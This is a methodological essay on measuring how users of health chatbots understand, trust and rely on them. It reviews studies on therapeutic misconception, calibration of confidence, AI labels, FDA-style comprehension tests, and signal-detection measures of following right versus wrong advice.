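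Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon document the marketing of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, well. The company's website stated that the app should not replace clinical care, but it also described Woebot as able to form a "therapeutic bond" and suggested that it could help where waiting lists and distance kept people from a therapist. These messages were mixed, but they don't show what readers believed after seeing them. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to see different versions of an advert and then ask what they expect from the app. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon cite no such experiment.

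The claim that users feel a bond with chatbots has the best support, because it is based on data from users. In a study by Darcy and colleagues that Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon cite, users felt that Woebot was "a real person that showed concern", although the app reminded them that it was not. Woebot also praised its users with phrases such as "I'm really proud of you". But emotional attachment is a different outcome from false belief, and people can feel that a chatbot cares about them without expecting it to help in a crisis.

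The argument about design is that a chatbot trained on data from some groups will serve other groups badly, even though people in those groups expect it to work for them. Its examples are IBM's Watson for Oncology, which critics faulted for relying on American studies, and a computer program in which ChatGPT selected people for torture by their country of origin. Neither example involves users' beliefs. Bias makes a system worse, but users have a misconception only if they assumed the system would work equally well for them.

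Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon argue that an app offering self-help at any hour can mislead people about their autonomy by persuading them that they are dealing with their illness independently, when a lack of accessible care is part of what keeps them ill. This is plausible for some users, but there is no direct evidence for it. It would also be hard to test, because no fact settles whether someone is "dealing with" an illness.

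### Asking users directly

Factual questions with right answers are the easiest way to measure belief, and research on clinical trials shows that they can work. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2017) used a ten-item questionnaire that earlier researchers had validated on 220 trial participants. Scores run from 10 to 50, with higher scores indicating more misconception. The researchers asked 154 patients to consider joining a hypothetical trial for their own illness. Half first watched a 12-minute slideshow on why trials assign treatments by chance and restrict doses.

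Patients who received only the standard consent information scored 30.9 on average, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale. Those who also saw the slideshow averaged 24.9 according to the results table, or 26.4 according to the abstract. The six-point difference in the table (interval 2.0 to 10.0) is equivalent to correcting two or three of the ten answers. A similar scale for health chatbots would let researchers compare products and see whether an explanation had worked.

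The main difficulty in testing these beliefs is agreeing on the correct answers. At a workshop in 2005, Henderson and colleagues discussed a question about whether a study's purpose was to help only the patients enrolled in it, only future patients, or both. The experts all rejected the first answer but could not agree on which of the other two was right. Chatbot research has the same problem. *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges* reports that some students thought AI could offer therapy comparable to a human professional's, and classes this belief as therapeutic misconception. Whether a given chatbot can match a therapist for a given problem is an open question for trials, so it makes a poor test item. Whether anyone reads the messages is a much safer one.

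Factual questions also miss beliefs the researchers did not think of. Researchers can instead ask users to explain the chatbot in their own words, for example by telling a friend what happens after they send a message about chest pain. Some will mention a nurse or an ambulance without prompting. These explanations take longer to score, and two people should score each one independently because many will be ambiguous.

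Interviewers can also ask why someone holds a belief, but many interview studies are about systems that do not exist yet. In *From Efficiency to Meaning*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 23 adolescents aged 14 to 17, who tried ChatGPT and then imagined how AI might help a mother with coeliac disease in 2035. Misconceptions about AI affected how much the participants trusted it. This is useful to designers, but researchers cannot check whether a belief about an imaginary product is true.

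Very few health studies directly measure what users believe about the chatbot. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles. Of the 32 that discussed harms in general without new data, only two mentioned therapeutic misconception. This counts mentions in one part of the literature, so it is only weak evidence that measurement is rare. Apart from some AI-literacy items used by Zhou and colleagues, no published study appears to ask users of a health chatbot factual questions about it and score their answers.

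### Predicting when the chatbot is right

Beliefs about errors need a different kind of test, because a user who says that a chatbot is right 80% of the time may be correct on average but not know which answers to doubt. However, most people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said that they could generally recognise when ChatGPT was accurate, especially on a familiar subject.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this ability in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using general-knowledge and exam questions. They used three models released between 2022 and 2024: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each of the 301 participants, recruited in the United States, saw 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

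The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, which is the probability that a model assigns to its answer. Users normally don't see it. In one illustration, a model assigns a probability of 0.46 to a wrong answer, while a person who reads its fluent explanation estimates 0.95.

The first comparison concerns calibration. The researchers sorted the answers into groups by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

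expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × difference between average confidence and share correct)

The difference counts as positive in either direction. Suppose that users rate 100 answers from a health chatbot, with these invented results:

| Users' average confidence | Answers | Share correct | Difference | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
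| 90% | 50 | 60% | 30 points | 15 points |
| 70% | 30 | 50% | 20 points | 6 points |
| 40% | 20 | 45% | 5 points | 1 point |

The users' calibration error is 15 + 6 + 1 = 22 points. On average, they are 74% confident and the chatbot is right 54% of the time, so they overestimate it by 20 points. The calibration error is 2 points larger because it adds the 1-point underestimate in the last group, while the average subtracts it. If the model's own confidence had a calibration error of 8 points on the same answers, the calibration gap, as Steyvers and colleagues define it, would be 22 − 8 = 14 points.

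For all three models, participants' calibration error was much larger than the model's own. It was about 29 points for people judging GPT-3.5. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the error came from overconfidence.

This probably exaggerates how far people overrate chatbots in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately chose many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of the full set correctly. Participants who had learned from experience that chatbots are usually right would have looked overconfident on these questions.

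That objection is weaker against the second comparison, which concerns discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a user rates their confidence in two right answers at 90% and 70%, and in two wrong ones at 80% and 60%. The right answer has the higher rating in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random ratings would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

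| | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The participants therefore did only slightly better than chance. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject scored 0.600 at judging GPT-3.5 on it, against 0.579 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. But few participants rated their own knowledge highly, so this does not show that a nurse would judge medical answers equally badly.

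Longer explanations made participants more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling which were correct. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's confidence, so that an uncertain answer began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", participants' confidence moved closer to the model's and they became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, because they now knew when to doubt the model but not what to choose instead. Doubt may be more useful in health, where an unsure user can often ask a doctor.

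The experiment would need changes to test beliefs about health chatbots. Participants read each answer before judging it, so their ratings reflect both their beliefs about the model and their reactions to the text. To measure belief alone, a tester could show people only the questions and ask which ones the chatbot will get right. The questions would also need to be harder for the model. If it answers 98% of them correctly, as the best models now do on licensing exams, a set of 100 contains only two errors to predict. Triage cases with missing information would work better, since models still handle many of these badly.

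### A precedent in drug labels

Regulators already require some companies to test whether the public understands a health product. People buy non-prescription medicines without a doctor to explain them, so US law requires labels that ordinary people are likely to read and understand. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes asks a manufacturer to show this with a label comprehension study. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) explains how to run one.

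The company first decides which messages on the label matter most for safety and sets a target for the share of people who must understand each one. It recruits a varied sample that includes people with low literacy, whom it identifies with a reading test because years of schooling are an unreliable guide. Participants may look at the label while they answer. Most questions should require them to apply the information to a case. In one of the FDA's examples, participants must say whether it is okay for Sally, who is pregnant, to take Drug X. Half of those who guess will be right, so the interviewer also asks for a reason.

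The FDA also warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice option, since people who don't know the answer choose it because it sounds responsible. The warning applies even more to tests of chatbots, which often give that advice themselves.

A chatbot version might include questions like these:

- Ana writes that she has taken too many tablets, then closes the app. What happens next?
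- Ben mentioned last month that he takes a blood thinner. Today he starts a new chat and asks about painkillers. Does the chatbot have that information?
- Carla describes her chest pain. What can the chatbot find out about her heart, and how?
- David feels worse but has not opened the app for a week. Who knows about it?

An interviewer would ask "Why do you say that?" after each answer and compare the answer with an answer key written for that product. An update to the chatbot can change the correct answers, so the company would have to check the key and repeat the test more often than a drug company does. People also get their ideas about a chatbot from adverts and from talking to it, so participants should use the product before they answer.

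The FDA sets no general pass mark. The target should reflect how much harm a misunderstanding could do, and the product passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above the target. As an illustration, a chatbot developer might choose 90% for Ana's question and 80% for Ben's. If 276 of 300 participants (92%) answered Ana's question correctly, the interval would start at about 89% and the product would fail. With 285 correct answers (95%), the interval would start at about 92% and the product would pass.

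A high score on one essential question should not make up for a low score on another. The FDA usually requires a label to pass on every primary message. It also wants results for people with low literacy reported separately, and a chatbot test should report them that way too.

### "It is only a program"

A harder case is a woman with depression who talks to a general-purpose chatbot every evening. When a researcher asks what the chatbot is, she says it is only a program. But she has stopped telling her sister how she feels, because she expects the chatbot to notice if she gets worse.

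There may be no contradiction here, because a program can detect signs of distress, as the one in Jane's story did. But a tester should separate the several claims in her expectation. The chatbot may recognise despair in tonight's message, yet be unable to compare it with what she wrote in spring, and do nothing if she becomes too ill to write. If so, she is right about its nature and partly wrong about what it can assess. Her average score across the seven subjects in the table would be good, but it would hide the one mistake that could endanger her.

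Researchers face a harder case if she answers every question correctly, including the one about David, but still behaves as if someone were watching over her. They then have to decide whether to count her stated belief or the one her behaviour implies. The argument for counting her stated belief is that behaviour has many causes. She may, for example, have stopped calling because her sister is tired of the subject. The FDA separates comprehension from behaviour for a similar reason. In its guidance, it says that comprehension does not predict what people will do, excludes questions about intentions and leaves behaviour to separate studies of actual use.

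The argument for studying the beliefs implied by what users do, and not only what they say, is that people can repeat an explanation without applying it. Woebot's users felt that it was a person even though they had been told it was not. This is weak evidence, because the feeling does not show what they expected the app to do for them. A study that compared users' answers about a health chatbot with how they then behaved would provide stronger evidence.

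A reasonable compromise is to treat answers about concrete situations as the user's beliefs, give little weight to general statements such as "it is only a program", and record behaviour separately as reliance. Where these conflict, the researcher should ask why. The woman might reply that a company this large must have people who deal with emergencies. That is a false belief that the questions missed, and someone can correct it. Or she might say that she knows nobody is there, but it feels as if somebody were. Her belief is then accurate, and reminding her that the chatbot is a program will probably change nothing.

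## Trust in medical answers, good and bad

Someone who knows exactly what a chatbot is may still trust its answers too much. Researchers who measure this trust often draw on older work about trust between people. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), who studied trust in online health information, start from a model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman that defines trust as accepting vulnerability to what someone else does. People accept this vulnerability when they expect the other party to be competent, mean well and follow acceptable principles.

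Questionnaires turn these expectations into statements for people to rate. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) print a good set in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. They put these statements to patients in Boston who had just talked to an AI system from Google:

| Part of trust | Statement |
|---|---|
| Competence | AI is "capable and qualified for having a meaningful clinical conversation with me" |
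| Honesty | "This chatbot is honest and trustworthy" |
| Goodwill | AI "looks out for what is important to me" |
| Willingness to act | "I am willing to use artificial intelligence before a visit with my doctor" |

A user may think a chatbot is good at medicine but suspect that the company behind it wants to sell something. *Can users trust AI doctors?* (2026) therefore treats perceived honesty and perceived ability as separate judgements, each of which could make people more willing to follow the advice. Willingness to act is less closely tied to trust than these two judgements are, since people sometimes act on advice they doubt.

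Sun and colleagues used a longer scale, which averaged ratings of 13 statements about a piece of health information. Some are plainly about trust, such as "I feel I can believe the information". Three are about ease of reading, such as "The structure of the information is clear". People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.92 out of 1). But this consistency does not show that all 13 statements measure trust, and a clearly written falsehood would score well on the three about ease of reading.

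Even a perfect trust scale could not show over-trust by itself, because an average of 4.2 out of 5 may be too high or too low, depending on how good the answers are. Researchers also need a set of answers that includes some bad ones, and someone qualified to judge them.

### Ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) included both good and bad medical answers in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. They took medical questions and doctors' answers from an online health platform and had GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, answer the same questions. Physicians then sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy. The 300 participants, who were not medical experts, evaluated the doctors' answers and both kinds of AI answers.

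Participants could not reliably tell AI answers from doctors' answers. They rated the high-accuracy AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, which may be fair. Worryingly, the low-accuracy AI answers scored about as well as the doctors'. Participants also reported a strong tendency to follow potentially harmful advice in these low-accuracy answers and to seek unnecessary medical attention. This tendency was at least comparable to their response to the doctors' answers.

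This is good evidence of over-trust, because physicians had judged the answers to be poor. The comparison with doctors is weaker, because a doctor who answers a stranger on a website cannot examine the patient, has no records and may write only a few lines. The experiment therefore does not show that people trust bad AI advice as much as they trust their own doctor.

Comparing the accurate AI answers with the inaccurate ones avoids this problem. Participants rated the accurate ones above the doctors' answers and the inaccurate ones about equal to them, so they may have noticed some of the difference in quality. If so, they trusted the inaccurate answers less, but still far too much.

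GPT-3 is several generations old, and today's models give inaccurate answers much less often. Users therefore meet fewer bad answers, but this is little evidence of how they react to one. Later models also write better, so their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot than GPT-3's. The experiment needs repeating with current models.

### What an AI label does to trust

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found what looks like the opposite in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. They ran two preregistered experiments, one with 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities and one with 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read the same four exchanges, about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. The researchers varied only the stated source, which was a doctor, an AI chatbot, or an AI chatbot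 whose answers a doctor had revised.

Participants in the first experiment rated the advice on seven-point scales, for example from "extremely unreliable" to "extremely reliable". Those who believed a doctor had written it rated it as more reliable (d = 0.28, interval 0.13 to 0.43) and more empathetic (d = 0.27) than those who believed AI had. Both effects are small, and the label made no difference to how easy people found the advice to understand.

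Mentioning a doctor's supervision in the AI label did not help, even though that was the only true label. Reis and colleagues had produced every answer with ChatGPT 3.5, and a physician had then edited it and checked its accuracy.

The second experiment gave similar results and added a question about willingness to follow the advice, which was lower with either AI label (d of at least 0.31). At the end, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. With the doctor label, 19.3% did so, compared with 18.5% with the AI label and 22.9% with the combined label, and these differences were within the range of chance. People who rated AI advice lower were still just as curious about the tool. However, saving a link involves no commitment, so it is weak evidence of whether they would follow the advice.

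The second experiment also excluded the 9.4% of participants who could not say afterwards which source they had been shown. That is reasonable for measuring the effect of a belief, but it means the result applies to people who notice the label. A small notice under a chat window would probably have a weaker effect.

Even doctors lose some trust when they use AI, including for administration, which hardly affects the quality of medical advice. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a fictional doctor. Trustworthiness averaged 3.88 when the description did not mention AI and 3.66 when it said the doctor used AI only for administration.

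More recent data suggest that people still find health advice less credible when it is attributed to AI. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) surveyed 1,502 US adults on 14 and 15 July 2025. It attributed advice to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data or ChatGPT, and participants rated the advice's credibility from 1 to 5. The human nurse's advice scored highest. But participants generally regarded the AI sources as competent, and those who were sceptical of conventional medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent than other participants did. A single average for the public therefore doesn't show that some people may trust advice more when it is labelled as AI.

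### Trusting the text and distrusting the label

Shekar and colleagues tested how people respond to text written by AI, while Reis and colleagues tested how people respond to being told that AI wrote a text. People can like AI-written text even if they dislike being told that AI wrote it. Shekar and colleagues found signs of both, since participants trusted the accurate AI answers more when told they came from a doctor.

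Sun and colleagues separated the two effects by independently varying who wrote the answers and how they were labelled. Their 142 participants, about 90% of them under 35, read answers to six health questions. Half read answers by health professionals, and half read answers by a version of GPT-4 from January 2024. Each person saw three answers labelled as human and three labelled as AI, and nobody was told that a label might be false. The average trust scores, out of 5, were as follows.

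| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by professionals | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

The AI label lowered trust by 0.25 points for the professionals' text and 0.20 for GPT-4's. When the labels were the same, readers trusted GPT-4's text slightly more than the professionals', by 0.06 points under the human label and 0.11 under the AI label. When both texts were labelled correctly, readers trusted GPT-4's less.

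The effect of the label is fairly secure because each participant saw both labels, but the effect of the text is much less so. Sun and colleagues report the text effect as statistically significant, but a gap this small between groups of about 70 people would normally be within the range of chance. The gap may also reflect readability. Averaged over both labels, GPT-4 led by 0.08 points on a 13-item scale, and an advantage of about a third of a point on the three reading items alone would produce that lead. Some participants wrote that AI uses simpler words than professionals do.

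*Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025) reports a similar pattern among licensed mental health clinicians. Their guesses about whether psychological advice came from AI or an expert were about as accurate as chance, yet they rated advice higher when they believed an expert had written it. The cause is unclear, because clinicians may have assumed that advice they liked came from an expert. Reis and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the labels at random.

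Even if an AI label lowers readers' trust in an answer, they may still trust it too much. The AI-labelled answers in Sun and colleagues' survey averaged 3.82, well above the midpoint of 3. If a dangerous answer scored 4.0 with a doctor's name on it and 3.8 with an AI label, readers would still trust it far too much. The label would help them only if it lowered their trust in wrong answers more than in right ones. These experiments cannot show whether it does, because the researchers had checked the answers and removed errors or harmful content.

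It is less clear how these findings apply to actual chatbot users, who know that they are talking to AI, as in the labelled conditions, but have chosen to do so. Reis and colleagues assigned labels to everyone, including people who would never ask a chatbot about their health. In KFF's spring poll, trust was far more common among people who had used AI for physical health than among those who had not, so an AI label may lower trust less among regular users. Shekar and colleagues' unlabelled answers are closer to what people read when a friend forwards a chatbot's reply or a website does not disclose how it produced its text.

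### Eye movements and heartbeats

Questionnaires depend on what people are willing and able to report, and participants may give the answer they think researchers want. Sun and colleagues therefore looked for physical signs of trust. They had 40 people read the same kinds of answers in a laboratory while an eye tracker followed their gaze and sensors recorded their heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature.

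Eye movements and pupil size varied with both the author and the label of the text. Heart rate variability, which tends to fall under stress, and skin temperature varied with the label. The researchers trained computer models on these signals and tested them on people left out of the training data. The models distinguished high from low trust scores with 73% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing, and human from AI text with 65% accuracy.

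This is a real signal, but not an independent measure of trust, because the models learned to predict scores on the same 13-item questionnaire. So they would reproduce its faults, including any confusion of trust with readability. The signals are also ambiguous. A reader may look at a sentence for a long time because it is convincing or because it seems wrong. Sun and colleagues describe the signals as indirect and suggest using them alongside questionnaires, for example to decide when a reader needs more information about the source.

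### When people prefer the worse advice

People judge medical advice partly by whether it fits what they expect. In one scenario, about chest discomfort, Landrum and colleagues gave some participants the expected advice to seek emergency care. Others read that a heart attack was unlikely and that the patient should treat acid reflux. Both answers were meant to be accurate for the case described, but participants found the expected one more credible. Across the chest pain and cholesterol scenarios, expectation mattered as much as the source and sometimes more, and its effect was stronger for chest pain.

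Caution may explain part of the result for chest pain, since the expected advice was also the safer choice. Still, people's expectations can lead them to trust inaccurate answers or distrust accurate ones, even when nobody is misled about the source.

In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), Raghunath, Thies and Jain studied this conflict in Bangalore, where many patients are used to treatments that medical guidelines discourage. In July 2024 they showed 200 adults on a large campus, from kitchen staff to engineers, screenshots of invented WhatsApp conversations with chatbots. Two local physicians had helped to write the cases. The chatbots asked similar questions and reached the same correct diagnosis, but recommended different treatments:

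| Case | Advice that follows guidelines | Advice that follows local custom |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 35 with a cold | Rest, fluids, steam, and paracetamol if the fever rises | Rest, fluids, steam and five days of antibiotics |
| Child of 18 months with viral diarrhoea | Rehydration solution and zinc | Rehydration solution and an antidiarrhoeal drug |
| Woman of 20 with tension headaches | Painkillers by mouth if the pain is severe | A paracetamol injection |

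Participants said whose advice they would accept in each case, and the researchers counted a chatbot as preferred if a participant chose it at least twice. Most of the first 100 participants preferred the chatbot that followed local custom, so a developer who measured quality by acceptance would have released the worse product. But someone whose doctors have always prescribed antibiotics for a cold may reasonably see a chatbot that recommends only rest and steam as less competent.

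For another 100 people, Raghunath and colleagues added a short note to the guideline advice. In the child's case, the note said that antidiarrhoeal medicine can stop diarrhoea quickly but that doctors do not recommend it for children under two. Preferences shifted towards the guideline advice among both more and less educated people.

The note may have worked because it addressed what participants already believed. But it also said the rival treatment was wrong, and the other chatbot's conversation included no reply. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding an equally confident note to the bad advice. If that note drew just as many people to the bad advice, the notes would be making advice more persuasive without helping people to recognise good advice. Participants also chose between two written conversations, whereas a parent with a sick child would usually see only one.

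### Patients who tried Google's system

Brodeur and colleagues also looked at trust when they tested Google's chatbot AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from April to November 2025. AMIE took patients' medical histories by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after that. Of the 114 patients who began a conversation, 100 finished it, and the analysis covers the 98 who also attended their appointment.

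The researchers measured attitudes before the conversation, after it and after the appointment, using the General Attitudes towards AI Scale. Scores improved after the conversation by more than chance would explain and stayed at the higher level. However, the scale covers AI in general, with statements such as "I am impressed by what artificial intelligence can do" and "I think artificial intelligence is dangerous", so a patient could become less afraid of AI without believing AMIE's diagnosis.

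The questions about AMIE itself drew less favourable answers. Fewer than half of the patients agreed that it was honest and trustworthy, and fewer than half agreed that it would keep their information confidential, yet most would be happy to use it again. Ratings were unfavourable in fewer than 10% of cases, so many patients were neutral. That seems sensible after one conversation, since a patient has little way of knowing whether a system is honest or where the data go.

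AMIE's trust ratings were also lower than in earlier simulations, where actors played the patients. Actors have no private medical information to protect, which may explain part of the difference.

The study's results are hard to apply to chatbots that people use alone. A physician watched each conversation over a video call, then talked to the patient and corrected any errors. In one case, AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. Patients filled in the survey only after this talk, so their answers reflect the doctor's endorsement or corrections as well as the chatbot itself.

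Without a comparison group, Brodeur and colleagues also cannot rule out that attitudes would have improved just as much after a chat with a nurse, or because a doctor had given the patient extra attention. The patients had volunteered, knew someone was watching and received $25 or, later, $50. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. The researchers acknowledge that being observed may have raised the ratings, and they present their study as a test of feasibility.

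The study did have a standard for judging the answers, the final diagnosis that physicians established from each patient's records eight weeks after the appointment. AMIE's list had included that diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases. Researchers could compare the trust of these 88 patients with that of the other ten, but ten people are too few for a firm result. A larger study with the same design could test whether patients trust the system less when it is wrong.

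### The same score for a better model

Suppose that users give a weak chatbot an average trust score of 3.9 out of 5 when 60% of its answers are right. Two years later, similar users give 3.9 to its successor, which is right 95% of the time. A score of 3.9 does not correspond to any particular accuracy, so these scores can't show whether users trusted either model the right amount. The score might be too high for the old model and right for the new one, right for the old model and too low for the new one, or too high for both.

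If better answers deserve more trust, a score of 3.9 cannot be right for both models. However, users may also have changed how they use the scale. People used to good chatbots may mean more by "agree" than they did two years earlier. Researchers can check for this by showing some of the old answers to the new users. If those answers now score 3.1, users have become more demanding, and trust has risen even though the average has not changed.

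A more serious problem is that the average says less and less about errors as the model improves. In this invented example, one group of users trusts every answer equally, and another notices most errors:

| | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Average, old model (60% right) | Average, new model (95% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who notice no errors | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
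| Users who notice most errors | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

With the old model, the averages differ by 0.7 points, which clearly shows that the second group is more careful. With the new model, the averages are identical because only a twentieth of its answers are wrong. Yet the first group would believe the new model when it mistakes a heart attack for a strained muscle, and the second group probably would not. A tester therefore has to report trust in right and wrong answers separately, and include many more wrong answers than users would normally see.

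The first group's trust could still matter even if a model is right 95% of the time, because the harm depends on which 5% it gets wrong. Mistakes about chest pain could kill people, while the same number of mistakes about colds would do little damage. The model also may not stay that accurate. Companies can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing its name or appearance, as happened halfway through the Boston study. If the replacement were worse, users who cannot recognise a bad answer would have no reason to trust it less.

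## Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Wrong answers do most of their harm when people act on them, so researchers also measure reliance, meaning what users do with an answer regardless of what they think of it.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, explain why people's reliance on a machine can differ from their trust in it. Their review covers machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. It uses a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so other factors can stop trust from leading to reliance. An operator who trusts a machine may have no time to switch it on, or may think doing so isn't worth the effort. Likewise, a patient who trusts a chatbot's advice to see a doctor this week may be unable to get an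 appointment.

People can rely on a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. With chatbots, over-reliance means acting on wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones.

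### Experiments with planted errors

To measure how often people reject right advice and follow wrong advice, researchers show participants a set of answers that includes known errors, then count how many right and wrong answers the participants follow. The researchers add the errors because a good chatbot makes too few on its own to measure how people respond to them.

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, ran such an experiment in rural Rajasthan in August 2024. Their 61 participants were ASHAs, community health workers who support mothers and newborns in Indian villages. They had 15 years of experience on average, and none had used a chatbot built on a language model. The researchers wrote the answers themselves instead of using such a chatbot, and showed them as pictures of WhatsApp conversations.

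Each ASHA judged four answers and said whether she would follow them. About half of all the answers were wrong. Two of each ASHA's four answers were to questions that the official training settles clearly, such as when to give the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis. The other two were about situations where the official advice is hard to carry out. In one, a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family resists. The right answer was to keep counselling the family, and the wrong one was to stop.

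On the clear questions, the ASHAs would have followed 84.7% of the right answers and 58.7% of the wrong ones. The usual measures all start from these two rates:

| Measure | Formula | Clear questions | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right answers | right answers followed ÷ right answers shown | 84.7% | 85.5% |
| Acceptance of wrong answers (over-reliance) | wrong answers followed ÷ wrong answers shown | 58.7% | 61.7% |
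| Difference | acceptance of right answers − acceptance of wrong answers | 26.0 points | 23.8 points |
| d′ | z(acceptance of right answers) − z(acceptance of wrong answers) | 0.80 | 0.76 |

An ideal user would follow every right answer and no wrong ones, for a difference of 100 points. A difference of zero means that users are as likely to follow wrong answers as right ones.

The measure d′ comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell signals from noise. The theory assumes that the user judges how correct each answer seems and follows every answer that seems correct enough to pass some threshold. Right answers seem more correct than wrong ones on average, but the two sets of judgments overlap. d′ is the distance between their averages, in standard deviations. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For the clear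 questions, z(84.7%) is 1.02 and z(58.7%) is 0.22, so d′ is 1.02 − 0.22 = 0.80.

Calculating d′ separates a user's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from their general willingness to accept advice. A cautious user with a d′ of 0.8 who follows only 50% of right answers would follow 21% of wrong ones, a difference of 29 points. If the same user becomes much more willing to accept advice and follows 95% of right answers, they would follow 80% of wrong ones, and the difference falls to 15 points. Their d′ is still 0.8 because their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones has not changed.

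Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measure willingness separately as the response bias, c:

c = −½ × [z(acceptance of right answers) + z(acceptance of wrong answers)]

The value of c is negative when people tend to accept advice and positive when they tend to reject it. For the ASHAs' clear questions, c is −½ × (1.02 + 0.22) = −0.62, so they tended to accept the advice.

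Wadhwa and colleagues call the difference between the two acceptance rates "calibrated trust", but it measures discrimination. Calibration concerns the overall level of reliance:

excess reliance = share of all answers followed − share of all answers that were right

The excess is the percentage of answers a person follows minus the percentage that are right. Someone who follows a random 70% of the answers from a chatbot that is right 70% of the time has an excess of zero, even though they can't tell right answers from wrong ones. About 48% of the answers to clear questions were right, and the ASHAs followed about 71%, an excess of 23 points. That figure depends heavily on how many errors the researchers planted. If 95% of the answers had been right, the ASHAs would have followed too few of them at the same 71% rate.

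### Answers that people would have given anyway

A "yes" in this experiment does not always mean reliance. The ASHAs were stating an intention, and no patient was affected. Many also already knew the right answer. One said of a familiar question that she "didn't stop to think" when the chatbot confirmed what she did every day, so she would have done the same without it.

A stricter design asks for the participant's own answer first, then shows the AI's answer and allows a change. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this design with 46 dermatology physicians and a system built on Meta's Llama 4 Scout. They count only the cases in which relying on the AI could change the result:

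adoption of right advice = changes to the AI's right answer ÷ cases in which the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right

resistance to wrong advice = own right answers kept ÷ cases in which the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong

The physicians adopted right advice in 110 of 171 such cases (64.3%) and kept their right answers despite wrong advice from the AI in 31 of 48 (64.6%). Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the advice helped on balance.

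Other groups have relied on AI too little. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets, four on diagnosing skin or bowel lesions and most on AI systems other than chatbots. People adopted right AI advice that contradicted their own judgement only 34% of the time, and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to accept any. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, they would have done better to accept more of its advice. Committing to an answer first may make people reluctant to change it, which could explain part of the contrast with the ASHAs.

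### The same advice in four forms

Pooling the ASHAs' results obscures very large differences. Wadhwa and colleagues presented the advice as plain information, as what most ASHAs in the area do, as a story about one fellow ASHA, or as Health Department guidelines. The table shows how often the ASHAs would have followed each form.

| Form of the advice | Clear questions, right answers | Clear questions, wrong answers | Contested questions, right answers | Contested questions, wrong answers |
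|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain information | 81.8% | 55.6% | 85.7% | 53.3% |
| What most ASHAs do | 86.7% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| Story about a fellow ASHA | 75.0% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 100.0% |
| Health Department guidelines | 90.5% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 7.1% |

Each percentage comes from only 11 to 21 answers. The 9.1% is one answer out of 11, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 38%. Still, the main contrast is far too large to be due to chance. Across both kinds of question, the ASHAs accepted 34 of 36 wrong answers that came with a colleague's story and 2 of 25 that cited the Health Department.

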